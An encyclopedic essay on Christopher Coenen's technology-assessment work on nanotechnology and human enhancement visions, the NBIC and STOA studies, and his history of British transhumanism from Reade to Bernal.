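# Christopher Coenen on the history of transhumanism and visions of AI futures

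## Assessing visions of nanotechnology and converging technologies, 2001–2008

Christopher Coenen is a political scientist at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. He studies far-reaching visions of technology, such as machines that assemble any object from atoms, human minds copied into computers, and artificial intelligences far above the human level. He is more interested in how people use these visions now, when they apply for research money, draft policy or alarm the public, than in whether the technologies will ever exist. Much of his work concerns transhumanism, a worldview and movement whose followers want science and technology to radically transform the human body, mind and civilisation. He traces its ideas back to British writers active between about 1870 and 1930, above all the physicist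 J. D. Bernal.

According to ITAS's staff page *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*, he joined the institute in 2002 and worked until 2009 in the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which ITAS runs for the German parliament. He now heads a research group on health and the "technisation" of life. According to ZKM's biography *Christopher Coenen*, he has also been editor-in-chief of *NanoEthics*, a journal on the ethics of new technologies, since 2013, succeeding the founding editor, John Weckert. The journal has long covered more than nanotechnology, and the topics that Coenen (2022), in *Changes*, planned for its future collections include quantum technologies, neurotechnologies and space. He has also advised the European Parliament and co-wrote a study of human enhancement for it in 2009.

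Technology assessment is research into the possible consequences of technologies, done to advise parliaments, governments and the public. TAB does this for the Bundestag and its committees under a contract dating from 1990. Its readers are members of parliament from every party, who must vote on research budgets and regulation but mostly have no training in the science concerned. While working there on a study of nanotechnology, Coenen first had to decide how to treat ideas that sounded like science fiction but kept appearing in government documents.

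### A chapter of their own for the futurists

TAB began the study in 2001. In the final report, *Nanotechnologie*, Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003) defined the field as deliberately making or manipulating structures smaller than 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, a scale at which materials start to behave in new ways. Most of what they found was practical, such as harder coatings, better catalysts, and particles that carry drugs through cell membranes. The German research ministry's spending on nanotechnology rose from about 35 million euros in 2000 to more than 88 million in 2002.

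The popular picture of nanotechnology came largely from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made the word famous. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would put atoms in place one by one. With the right instructions, an assembler could build nearly anything the laws of nature permit, including another assembler. Because assemblers could copy themselves, goods would cost almost nothing. Drexler expected similar machines working inside the body to open an age of indefinite lifespans around 2040. He also feared that self-copying machines could escape control, consume the living world and leave behind what people came to call "grey goo".

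In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy accepted the premises of Drexler and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans and machines to merge, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make people superfluous, hand power to the few who controlled the machines, and perhaps end in grey goo, so researchers should stop developing them. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran contributions to the debate for months. Kurzweil replied that a ban would only drive the work underground. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, called the grey goo problem an impossible and childish fantasy.

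The timing was bad for the people building up nanotechnology as a research field. President Bill Clinton had launched the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and Drexler's ideas, which had helped to make the field exciting, were now making it frightening. In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*, Coenen (2014) later described how researchers and officials expelled Drexler from the "nano community". He used the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to separate science from whatever they want to keep out of it. TAB started its study while this was happening.

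Herbert Paschen, TAB's director at the time, decided that one chapter would cover the visions of Drexler and the transhumanists, and that a chapter on opportunities and risks would address some of their ethical implications. The visions would not appear in the chapters on the state of the science and its applications. A member of parliament could therefore read about nanotechnology in cars or hospitals without forming an opinion on assemblers, and could still find out why people were arguing about them.

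Coenen later admitted that this was boundary work too. In his account, the separate chapter unexpectedly gave the team room to look closely at who was promising what, and they found that the respectable side's promises were as grand as Drexler's. Paschen and colleagues filled a table with long-range visions from the circle around the American initiative, and warned that scepticism about Drexler, Joy and Kurzweil should not obscure these visions. Coenen writes that from then on he and his colleagues worried less exclusively about irrational public fears and began to examine the claims of scientists and science managers.

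He also reports that well-known scientists praised the chapter and that all parties in the Bundestag, though keener on nanotechnology than the study was, often repeated its warnings. Coenen was a participant, judging his own office's showpiece ten years later, but part of his account is better supported. *Nanofuturismus*, from June 2004, cites a motion by the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, who wanted the government's public information to include critical discussion of futuristic visions, both of salvation and of horror. In the debate of 6 May 2004, opposition speakers worried that the horror visions might endanger the technology, which is the half of the warning that a supporter of nanotechnology can easily accept.

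In the same article, Coenen conceded that many of the official long-term visions cannot be cleanly separated from Drexler's in content, which undercuts the division into chapters. Both draw on paradise, the golden age, Prometheus and the horn of plenty. The division was a practical device for advising a parliament and did not reflect a real difference in how speculative the two groups' visions were.

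### Vision assessment

To study the visions the team used a method that Armin Grunwald, then the new director of ITAS, had recently developed with colleagues, among them the Dutch political scientist John Grin. They called it vision assessment. Its starting point is that nobody can test a picture of the world in fifty years as one tests a forecast for next year, but that one can examine what the picture contains, who spreads it and what follows if people believe it. Grunwald divided the work into three steps:

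1. Vision analysis: the analyst separates the factual assumptions in a vision from the wishes and values, and finds out who promotes it, through which channels and with what effect.
2. Vision evaluation: the analyst judges how far present knowledge supports the factual part, what else would have to be true, and whose values and interests the vision serves.
3. Vision management: the analyst advises parliaments, agencies or the public on how to deal with the vision, for instance by funding research, organising public debate or developing more realistic guiding images.

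Drexler's claim that assemblers will build almost anything the laws of nature allow can be divided into two assumptions about physics (machines can place atoms reliably, and they can copy themselves) and a wish for abundance without labour or pollution. Its promoters in 2003 were the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded; Zyvex, a company that had set out to build his nanofactories; and the "extropians", a transhumanist group who disliked taxes and hoped for immortality. Novelists such as Neal Stephenson brought the idea to a wider public.

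The second step is to examine the physics. A runaway assembler would have to move about in a natural environment, recognise chemically complex surroundings and replicate itself, and the critics whom Paschen and colleagues cited expected robots to lack these abilities for a very long time. Drexler and Smalley debated the point in *Chemical & Engineering News* in the winter of 2003. Beyond feasibility, the TAB authors noted that such visions, despite the abundance they promise, carry the risk of a society split between those who control the technology and those who do not.

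The TAB report recommended studies of whether Drexler's machines were technically possible, and surveys of how far he had shaped the German public's idea of nanotechnology. Coenen saw a risk that if the results of the technical studies were hard to follow, the public might notice only that scientists were discussing Drexler seriously. In the US, early drafts of the nanotechnology act of 2003 called for a feasibility study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, but the version Congress passed called for one of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Drexler's followers complained that this made the study pointless. A spokesman for the nanotechnology industry was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler seriously.

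Paschen and colleagues had doubts about whether studying such visions was worth researchers' time. Critically examining the horror visions would use up money and thought that might then be lacking for more urgent questions, such as what nanoparticles do to the lungs. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann turned this worry into a general objection in 2007, in the first issue of *NanoEthics*. In his analysis, speculative ethics works with sentences of the form "if this technology becomes possible, then we must face these consequences". The "if" is forgotten by the end of the sentence, and an unlikely future seems as urgent as a present emergency. Because ethical concern is scarce, he argued, devoting it to immortality leaves less for problems that already exist.

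Coenen answers that the visions themselves already exist. Phillip Bond, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for technology, told a workshop in December 2001 that in Washington separating hype from hope might not matter much, since "hype and hope end up fueling the social passion that forms our policy". Bond added that this was how budgets got passed. Nordmann himself had remarked in 2004 that a field that uses visions to get funding attracts visionaries. In *Visions Making Sense of the Present and Co-Creating the Future*, Coenen (2017) concluded that people who make and use radical visions influence attitudes and funding policies, and so bear moral responsibility for them.

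The two positions are closer than they look. Nordmann's objection applies to an ethicist who debates the legal rights of uploaded minds, but hardly to an analyst who asks why a government official talks about uploading, because the analyst is studying the present. This answer works only if visions actually influence events, and the evidence from those years is mixed. Bond's statements are good evidence that visions were meant to have influence, though a promoter of hype has some reason to overestimate its effects. Coenen also cited a 2004 British survey in which the public showed very little awareness of nanotechnology and little sign of having been affected by the horror visions.

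### The NBIC initiative and the European answer

The workshop at which Bond spoke started the NBIC initiative, named after nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco, an influential science manager at the US National Science Foundation, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist there, organised the workshop, and the Department of Commerce co-sponsored it. Roco and Bainbridge reasoned that because living and lifeless matter consist of the same building blocks at the nanoscale, technologies that work at that scale would unite the sciences. The four fields would "converge", and the main use of their combined power would be to improve human performance.

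Paschen and colleagues set out the promises at length. With the right decisions and investments, the organisers expected within twenty years:

- fast connections between brains and machines, for use in factories, cars and war;
- bodies that resist stress, disease and ageing;
- an end to some disabilities altogether;
- bases on the Moon or Mars, built by robots.

By the end of the century there might be world peace and universal prosperity, and humanity might resemble a single brain with parts spread across the globe. According to Coenen, participants even seriously discussed uploading minds to computers. He also quotes a later text in which Bainbridge describes biological life as a long childhood before the real life in cyberspace. Leading figures in the initiative were condemning Drexler at the same time as these discussions.

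The European Commission responded by setting up an expert group, whose report Nordmann edited. *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, by Coenen, Rader and Fleischer, covered the Brussels conference of September 2004 that opened public discussion of the report. The experts redefined "convergence" to mean that a society first chooses a common goal and technologies then begin to support one another in reaching it. They left the list of fields open, included the humanities and social sciences, and dropped the emphasis on enhancing individuals.

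Coenen developed his own critique in two papers, one on "posthumanist technofuturism" (2006) and one on how visions of technology relate to utopian designs for society (2007). He drew on both in a long background paper for TAB, *Konvergierende Technologien und Wissenschaften* (Coenen 2008), which treated the initiative as a peculiar mixture of research policy and worldview. Some of the initiative's leaders had sought an open alliance with the transhumanists, and transhumanists and other futurists had come to shape much of the discussion of its ethical and political implications.

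The NBIC programme promises peace, plenty and an end to suffering, which writers of utopias have always wanted. Social utopias would achieve these goals by rearranging property, work and government, while leaving human beings more or less as they are. In the NBIC programme, engineers improve bodies and brains, and a better society is supposed to follow. Coenen records that critics of the debate objected to, among other things, the habit of offering technical fixes for social problems and the belief that technology develops along a path of its own.

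Transhumanists, as he describes them, also hope to escape death, the body and eventually the Earth, which no social reform could make possible. Such hopes traditionally belong to eschatology, the teaching about the last things, and Coenen thinks they set transhumanism apart from ordinary thinking about progress. He notes that some people now call for alternative visions, including social utopias, because the transhumanist visions of the future are so few and yet so influential. The distinction between social and eschatological hopes is useful, but it works better for classifying ideas than people, since Bernal, a socialist, held both at once.

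The 2008 paper presents the initiative's actual power as limited. The initiative never became an official programme like the National Nanotechnology Initiative. It peaked in 2003 and 2004, after which important backers, including some from military research, withdrew. Even at its height, few grants referred to the NBIC concept. Coenen wrote that in many respects the debate looked like a phantom discussion, a fierce quarrel over unrealistic visions, and he told the Bundestag that he saw no urgent need for political action. But he thought the quarrel mattered as a conflict over what human beings are and how they should live together.

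These findings bear on the reply to Nordmann because the NBIC visions influenced debate far more than funding, at least in the United States. Their largest effect on funding may have been indirect, through the European Union. By 2008 the EU had become the main political sponsor of "converging technologies" and had included the term in its seventh research programme, after defining it in deliberate contrast to the original American concept.

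### An ideological imbalance?

Coenen drew what he calls an important personal lesson from these years, that debates on new technology under transhumanist influence suffer from an "ideological imbalance". He first published the argument in 2009 and restated it in the 2014 essay. He describes opinions on technology as a spectrum. Participants in the debates put up a barrier against unscientific beliefs and fundamentalism at one end, among radical critics of technology and progress. At the other end, where transhumanism is strong, visions of technology blend into doctrines of salvation and myth, and no one puts up such a barrier. He thinks that marketing through such visions helps to break down scientific rationality itself.

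The NBIC workshop fits the description well. The National Science Foundation would probably not invite people to discuss the resurrection of the body as a research goal, yet its guests discussed uploading, which offers much the same thing by other means. Drexler's case is harder to explain, because scientists and officials vigorously excluded him even though he stood at the technology-friendly end of the spectrum. One could defend the argument by saying that they exclude visions that threaten the field's reputation, since grey goo frightened the public and uploading so far has not. That seems plausible, but it differs from Coenen's claim because it makes usefulness the test for admission, regardless of the direction of the belief.

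Coenen's account is harder to defend on the critics' side. Religious conservatives in the United States took part in the debate in those years and had influence with the president. In August 2001 George W. Bush ruled out federal funding for stem cell research that destroys embryos, and from 2003 the president's council on bioethics was among the critics of the NBIC initiative. Coenen himself thought a change of government might revive the initiative, because religious objections would then count for less. In Coenen's favour, such critics often argued in secular terms when they spoke in public. Bush, for example, warned that the world of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* had arrived. This perhaps suggests that religious arguments faced some barrier. In Europe, though, the Commission-backed discussion of enhancement included the whole range of views from transhumanists to religious conservatives,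 so it seems to have been open to both.

So the argument describes the American agencies and networks that promoted nanotechnology and convergence in the early 2000s well, but it is too broad as a statement about the debate in general. Coenen offers it as a lesson from experience and does not count cases. Someone could do so using the lists of workshop participants, expert panels and grant holders from those years, which would show which kinds of belief were included and on what terms.

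## Human enhancement and the European Parliament study, 2008–2013

The NBIC initiative had made better human performance a goal of research policy, and in 2008 the European Parliament asked for advice on how the European Union should respond. Its Science and Technology Options Assessment body (STOA) commissioned a study of "human enhancement" from ITAS and the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch centre for technology assessment. Coenen was the first-named of the study's seven authors. Another was Gregor Wolbring of the University of Calgary, who writes about disability and whose ideas Coenen was already using.

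The team consulted seventeen outside experts at two meetings, one on how enhancement unsettles existing ideas of health, disability and ethics, and the other on how to govern it. They discussed their policy proposals with experts in The Hague in October 2008, and with members of parliament and others at a workshop in the Parliament in February 2009. The study appeared that May.

### What counts as enhancement

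Much of the dispute over enhancement was about what the word meant. Some promoters used it so broadly that it covered education and chewing gum, which made a brain implant seem like the continuation of a very old practice. Many bioethicists used it for anything that goes beyond therapy, so they had to say where therapy ends. In *Human Enhancement*, Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues (2009) wanted a definition that politicians could use, and defined enhancement as a "modification aimed at improving individual human performance" through "science-based or technology-based interventions in the human body".

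Each part of the definition excludes something. "Individual" leaves out the improvement of the species, which the authors treated as part of the ideology around enhancement. "In the human body" leaves out ordinary tools, though the authors still paid attention to devices that people wear almost all the time. Schooling, exercise, food and "natural" drugs such as coca leaves also fall outside. The authors then sorted interventions into three classes:

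- Restoration returns a patient to the condition before a disease or injury, and is not enhancement.
- Therapeutic enhancement treats a disease or injury but leaves the patient better off than before, or corrects an inborn trait that doctors regard as a disease.
- Non-therapeutic enhancement has no disease to treat. A face-lift belongs here, because ageing is a natural process.

Under this scheme, an operation that gives a child born with a cleft lip typical functioning counts as enhancement, because the child never had that function before. Most parents would call it treatment. The authors accepted such odd results because they did not want to build a standard of the normal body into the definition, and they pointed out that health insurers could still pay for such operations as therapy.

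They also doubted that healing and enhancing could be kept separate in practice, because engineers can keep improving a device after it has made the patient well. In an example they borrowed from Grunwald, engineers build an artificial eye that works as well as a natural one, call it version 1.0 and start on version 2.0, which may be cheaper or may see in the dark.

Coenen and colleagues compared earlier surveys of the field to separate existing techniques from visionary ones, and they included a highly visionary technique only if it had received significant public money at least once. Much of that money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear, were in wide use, but people with good hearing had no reason to want one. The artificial hippocampus, a chip meant to take over the work of a brain region essential for memory,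 was far more visionary. Its developers hoped to help people with brain damage, and the project leader also spoke of cyborg soldiers. The British researcher Kevin Warwick's work fell between the two, since his experiments succeeded but he was their only subject. He had electrodes implanted in a nerve of his arm and used them to steer a robotic hand over the internet and to receive ultrasonic signals.

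The authors concluded that most of the technologies under discussion were still therapeutic and often left their users well below normal function. They argued that promoters obscured this by presenting enhancement in two conflicting ways, as something people have always done and as a coming break in the history of the species.

### Five strategies and a proposed committee

The study compared five strategies for the EU.

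| Strategy | What it would involve | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Forbidding any technology that alters "human nature" | Someone must define human nature; some techniques are already in use |
| Laissez-faire | Leaving matters largely as they were | Unequal national rules, travel abroad for enhancement, no criteria for EU research funding |
| Reasoned pro-enhancement | Funding research on non-therapeutic enhancement within existing ethical rules, and discussing looser rules on drugs, doping and reproduction | Possible conflict with European values; late side effects; doubtful economic gains |
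| Reasoned restrictive | Applying the precautionary principle, asking whether other solutions work better, perhaps banning military uses | Needs explicit criteria; other regions may gain a competitive advantage |
| Case by case | Judging each proposal with experts and the people affected, under a common framework | Permanent regulatory work; no general EU position |

Participants in the consultations agreed with the authors that the first two strategies were neither desirable nor realistic. A ban would have required agreement on human nature, which philosophers have not reached, and would have prohibited some techniques that people already used and valued. Laissez-faire would only have postponed regulation. Because patients can move freely within the EU, citizens of a country with strict rules would travel to a lenient one, and the stricter country would come under pressure to relax its rules.

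The other three strategies remained because each allowed different technologies to be treated differently. In practice they differ less than the table suggests, because a restrictive policy also has to examine technologies one at a time and a case-by-case policy also needs general criteria. They differ mainly in the burden of proof. The restrictive approach requires evidence that a new technique is better than the alternatives, whereas the pro-enhancement approach starts from a willingness to fund it. The workshop participants seemed to favour judging case by case.

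All three needed shared standards, which did not exist. Roberto Mordacci, an Italian philosopher at the workshop, suggested permitting an enhancement if it does not intentionally disfigure the body or narrow a person's desires, and does not impair reasoning, free choice or equal dignity. His example of narrowed desire was a person made to want only to run. The criteria easily rule out such extreme cases, but are less useful for deciding whether a tired student should be allowed to take a pill.

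Coenen and colleagues therefore proposed a European body to work out the standards. It could be a temporary committee of the Parliament, like the one on human genetics in 2000, or a working group of the Commission that included members of parliament, like the one on genetic testing in 2004. The body was to assess the risks and social effects of enhancement technologies, advise on which research the EU should fund, define how far member states could act independently, and start a public debate. It was also to monitor radical visions without letting them dominate its work.

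### What the Parliament and the Commission did

Three years later, on 26 April 2012, Coenen presented the study again in the Parliament, at a workshop that STOA held with the Conference of European Churches. The slides, *Human Enhancement Study* (Coenen, Smits and colleagues, 2012), still argued for a temporary body and mentioned no step towards creating one.

The Commission funded further research from November 2010 to 2012 through EPOCH, a project on the role of ethics in governing new technologies, with human enhancement as the main example. According to ITAS's *Ethics in Public Policy-Making*, the University of Bristol coordinated the project and ITAS led the work on enhancement and European policy. The 2012 slides describe the institute's part in the STOA study as a decisive factor in winning EPOCH, which was carried out in part by the same people and was thus the study's clearest effect.

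In a survey of thirteen European countries for EPOCH, published in *Ethics in Policy-Making*, Coenen and Ferrari (2012) found many or prominent activities on human enhancement in six: Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In the other seven, including France, Italy and Poland, such activities were rare or absent. Parliamentary activity was very rare in all thirteen, though a few committees had dealt with enhancement, mostly when they discussed technology assessment or doping.

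In February 2008, before the study appeared, the Commission proposed a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Under the code, research organisations were not to pursue non-therapeutic enhancement that leads to addiction, or research aimed solely at illicit enhancement of the body. The rule was narrow and applied to only one field of research, which points to a difficulty that Coenen and his colleagues soon made central to their work.

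### Drugs for concentration

The STOA study had described enhancement as a perspective on developments in science, medicine and society. *Visions and Ethics in Current Discourse on Human Enhancement* (Ferrari, Coenen and Grunwald, 2012) refined this idea, arguing that enhancement is a goal and that, strictly speaking, there is no separate class of enhancement technologies, because any technology that serves the goal becomes one.

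Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, shows what they meant. It is a treatment when a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder takes it, but a healthy student who takes the same tablet before an exam is attempting non-therapeutic enhancement. Because only the user and the purpose differ, a law on "enhancement drugs" would have to regulate uses of ordinary medicines. An ethicist judging such drugs has to ask what each does, to whom, and under what conditions.

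Ferrari and colleagues thought this step was missing from much of the ethical debate. The debate rested on the assumptions that many people already took the drugs, that the drugs worked and would soon work much better, and that ethicists had to act at once to keep up.

Figures on the use of drugs for cognitive enhancement were weak. In an informal poll in the journal *Nature*, 20 per cent of 1,400 respondents from 60 countries reported taking prescription drugs for focus, concentration or memory without a medical reason, but it was unclear how they had come to the poll. A German health insurer surveyed 20,000 workers and estimated that 1 to 2 per cent used "doping" drugs. This figure included antidepressants, and some newspapers reported it as up to two million Germans. A more careful German study of 1,035 school pupils and 512 university students found that 1.55 per cent of the pupils and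 0.78 per cent of the students had ever used prescription stimulants to improve their thinking.

The evidence that the drugs worked was no better. A single dose of methylphenidate moderately improved spatial working memory in some studies. It also made people more vigilant but weakened their control over their attention. Modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, helped people who had gone without sleep to perform simple, tiring tasks. In most studies it did not improve memory, and in one experiment it led people to overrate their performance. Coenen and Ferrari reported that 400 milligrams of modafinil did about as much for alertness over two to four hours as 600 milligrams of caffeine, roughly six cups of coffee. Modafinil falls within the STOA definition, but coffee probably does not, because it is a food or a natural drug. This is a problem if a definition should group things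 by their effects on people.

If no drug is known to be safe and effective for healthy people, it is too early to ask whether adults should be free to take one, which is the most common question in the debate. Ferrari and colleagues proposed asking instead why a society would accept lower safety standards for healthy people than for patients, who pays for the research, and what makes people want the effect. Their argument takes up Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics.

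Their criticism applies in part to Coenen's own earlier work. The 2009 STOA study called it "highly probable" that research on dementia would soon produce, as a by-product, more effective drugs for healthy users. Coenen's slides from April 2012 attributed a weaker version of this forecast to "others", and the article published that September listed the expectation among the assumptions it criticised. Several reviews of the evidence had appeared since 2009, which gave him good reason to change his mind.

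The criticism is less fair to some of its targets. Henry Greely and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2008 that competent adults should be able to use such drugs, also called for research on the risks and benefits for healthy users. Ferrari and her co-authors said that weak evidence should lead to either more research or less excitement, and Greely's group had called for more research. But the general complaint about speculation has outside support. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, an analysis of citations in bioethics journals, found that none of the most prominent papers under its topic "Enhancement" dealt with existing technologies.

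### The performance society

Coenen explained the wide discussion of drugs that hardly worked by looking at the society discussing them. In *Schöne neue Leistungssteigerungsgesellschaft?* (TAB-Brief, 2008), he asked whether the *Leistungsgesellschaft*, a society that rewards achievement, was turning into a *Leistungssteigerungsgesellschaft*, a society bent on raising performance. For much of the twentieth century, an employee could do just what the job required. Coenen argued that over the previous three decades, insecure careers and looser social roles had pushed people to keep improving their capacity to perform. They had responded with lifelong learning, and might turn next to drugs or implants.

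He expected such technologies to enter society through disabled people and soldiers. Both might have strong motives to accept risky procedures, and the public thinks both deserve all possible help. Soldiers would also find it hard to refuse. DARPA at first advertised its research on brains and machines with visions of better fighters. From the middle of the decade, partly because of political opposition, it stressed help for wounded veterans, though the projects stayed much the same.

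Coenen saw hardly any lasting, comprehensive enhancement in existence, and thought few people would choose surgery where an external tool served as well. The surveys of drug use also suggest that enhancement was limited. They do not refute his idea, because people under pressure can also work longer hours or take another course, but it remains a hypothesis about motives. The STOA study acknowledged that the tendency might be confined to certain professions, and Ferrari and colleagues wrote only that a link between competition and enhancement would matter if someone could confirm it. A test would have to compare attitudes and behaviour across occupations with different degrees of competition.

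In the 2008 article, Coenen also drew on disability research to offer an alternative. Governments could support better working conditions and surroundings that obstruct people less, which would raise performance without altering anyone's body.

### Ranking people by ability

Coenen took the term "ableism" from Wolbring and used it for ideologies that grade people solely by the abilities they have and, above all, by those they lack. His example was the South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on two artificial lower legs. In 2007 a test in Cologne found that the legs gave Pistorius an unfair advantage, and a spokesman for the world athletics federation spoke of "techno-doping". In May 2008 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled for Pistorius because the federation had not proved an overall advantage. Society called Pistorius disabled, but his opponents now considered him too able.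 Coenen feared that technical changes to the body would create new rankings of this kind, in which unmodified people might be considered deficient.

He accuses no ethicist by name in that article, but his criticism is relevant to the British philosopher John Harris. The STOA study cited Harris as an example of increasingly radical positions because he had called enhancement a "moral obligation". If people ought to enhance themselves, those who cannot or will not may look like failures.

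Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher on the same side of the debate, offers an answer in his definition of enhancement, which *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* quotes as "an intervention which increases the chance of a person having a good life". This definition ranks interventions, not people, and an ability counts only if it helps someone live well. On this point Savulescu is further from ableism than the STOA study, which made "performance" the measure. The difficulty returns when someone has to estimate the chance of a good life, because a wheelchair user's chance depends partly on whether buildings have ramps. Savulescu's definition leaves open whether to change the person or the building, whereas Coenen's alternative starts with the building.

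Savulescu has also made a concession to people who value human beings as they are. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) examined the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias in favour of existing value. They concluded that it does not rule out enhancement in general and even supports some enhancements that preserve valuable human features, but they accepted that it may limit the means people should use. This answers a conservative objection but largely does not address Wolbring's, which concerns social hierarchy. The camps did have some contact, as Savulescu co-edited a 2011 book that included a chapter on the political results of the STOA study.

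### The 2010 volume

Coenen also thought the debate neglected its history. With Stefan Gammel, Reinhard Heil and Andreas Woyke, he held a workshop in Darmstadt in March 2009 on visions from about 1880 to 1950, which led to the book *Die Debatte über »Human Enhancement«* the following year. In its introduction, Coenen, Gammel and colleagues (2010) complained that the debate was becoming more ethical and less historical. They said writers grouped very different technologies together as "enhancement" and discussed the result in the abstract. Eugenics and utopia, which had been important in older discussions, now received little attention, and history was often reduced to a mention of *Brave New World*.

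The chapters supply some of what was missing. Thomas Möbius discusses Dostoevsky's attack on the belief that reason can plan human happiness. Nordmann reads D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as partly a rejection of the transhumanist ideas of its time. Nicolas Langlitz contrasts psychedelic drugs, which people have valued for spiritual and aesthetic experience, with drugs that promise better performance.

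A history of this kind can correct claims about what is new, including Coenen's own. It cannot settle whether a student should be allowed modafinil, and an idea with unpleasant origins may still be right. Andreas Kaminski's chapter is about "psychotechnics", a would-be engineering science of the mind that served business and advertising in the early twentieth century. It shared with enhancement the ideal of improving individual performance, so the performance society may be much older than the three decades Coenen gave it. In another chapter, Heil finds that present-day debate largely repeats what Bernal and two other British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley, worked out between the world wars. Coenen's own chapter traces the sources of their ideas in the preceding decades.

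## The British origins of transhumanism in Coenen's historical writing

Many European observers regard transhumanism as a product of American culture, or as science fiction presented as science. In *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, Coenen (2014) called this view too narrow and traced transhumanism to Britain between the 1870s and the 1930s. He interpreted it as an answer to Darwin, as the dream of an empire that would make political empires unnecessary, and as an ideology for technoscience, meaning research in which scientific knowledge is inseparable from technical intervention. He took his guiding question from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had wondered in passing whether such visions express "displaced eschatological needs".

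### After Darwin

The earliest author Coenen discusses is Winwood Reade (1838–1875), an explorer of Africa who was in contact with Darwin. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the human body still bears the indelible stamp of its lowly origin. A year later, in a history of the world called *The Martyrdom of Man*, Reade wrote that human minds had outgrown bodies that "belong to the lower animals", and that science would one day transform those bodies "by means which we cannot conjecture". He imagined that future people would abolish disease, invent immortality and travel from sun to sun. They would also think and feel as one, as he supposed the members of a primeval clan had done. Coenen finds the nucleus of modern transhumanism in this vision, although Reade had no idea how any of it would work. Heil and Coenen (2013) note in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur* that the book's admirers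 included Winston Churchill, Cecil Rhodes, W. E. B. Du Bois and the novelist H. G. Wells.

Wells lectured on "The Discovery of the Future" at the Royal Institution in January 1902. He criticised the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had planned a new but static social order because he could imagine nothing higher than man. Wells said that people born since *On the Origin of Species* had no such excuse, because they knew that "man is not final". He pictured humanity's remote descendants standing on the Earth as on a footstool and laughing as they reached out among the stars.

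Coenen explains the tone of such passages with Immanuel Kant's idea of the sublime. For Kant, something vast or violent enough to dwarf us can also elevate us, because we discover that our reason is in one respect superior to it. Nineteenth-century geology, astronomy and biology had made nature seem much vaster and humanity much less important. Reade and Wells responded by presenting human progress itself as the overwhelming spectacle, which Coenen calls a new form of human self-assertion. This accounts well for the rhetoric but less well for the programme of replacing the body, since most readers of Darwin felt no need for that.

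### An empire over nature

In *New Atlantis* (1627), Francis Bacon gave his imaginary researchers the task of "enlarging of the bounds of human empire". Reade, writing at the height of British expansion, presented every earlier empire as a step towards humanity's rule over nature. In his account, even war, famine and slavery had been nature's instruments, and would fall out of use. Coenen reads this as an attempt to preserve the imperial dream by purifying it.

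Wells disliked militarism and nationalism and wanted a scientific world state, but he also feared it. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), the insect-like Selenites have a perfectly rational society and surgically shape some of their young into slaves. Yet in the film *Things to Come* (1936), for which Wells wrote the script, a leader who Coenen says was modelled on Bernal announces that the choice is "all the universe or nothing".

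The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a scientific way to achieve this vision. In *Daedalus*, a paper he read to a Cambridge society in February 1923, he predicted that biologists would grow embryos outside the womb (ectogenesis) and choose the parents for their ability. In a later essay, he imagined humanity's descendants on Venus looking back over forty million years as members of one telepathic superorganism. He wrote in the early 1930s that "myths have a very real influence in the present", and called Wells the greatest living mythologist. Coenen's vision assessment rests on much the same premise about the influence of such visions.

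Coenen believes that Haldane and Bernal, as communists, erased the last traces of racism from the project. This claim is too strong, at least for Haldane. The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier write in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) that Haldane attacked Nazi race science but never denied that peoples differ significantly mentally, and that he repeated old imperial claims such as the superiority of the Māori to indigenous Australians. They also date his conversion to Marxism to the 1930s, so he was a socialist but not yet a communist when he wrote *Daedalus*.

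### Bernal's essay

John Desmond Bernal, a Cambridge crystallographer in his late twenties, supplied the engineering that Reade had left out. Heil and Coenen call him the real founder of today's technofuturism, their term for the tradition of seeking to replace the human body rather than just perfect it, as eugenicists wanted to do.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) named three enemies of the rational soul: the forces of nature, the body, and human desires and stupidities. He predicted progress against each, assuming everything else stayed the same, and then combined the results. He warned that people confuse the future they want with the one that is coming, and that even the more enlightened prophets let their imagination stop at "some static Utopia".

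Bernal proposed overcoming the first enemy by leaving the Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's energy. Rockets would take people into space, where ships with metal sails acres wide might travel on the pressure of sunlight. Colonists would hollow out an asteroid and use the material to build a globe ten miles across for twenty or thirty thousand people, who would float inside it, perhaps with short wings. The globe would live on light and reproduce by building another globe beside itself. It would need no more government than a modern hotel. Later generations would set out for other stars and turn them into efficient heat engines.

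The part about the body, which interests Coenen most, begins with a physiologist who has broken his neck or worn out his body and must give up either his body or his life. "After all it is brain that counts", Bernal reasons in a passage that Coenen quotes, and a brain supplied with the right blood is alive. Bernal then imagines this as a normal stage of life. People begin in an "ectogenetic factory", spend 60 to 120 years on dancing, poetry and love-making, and then have their brains moved into cylinders with artificial limbs, extra senses and control over distant machines.

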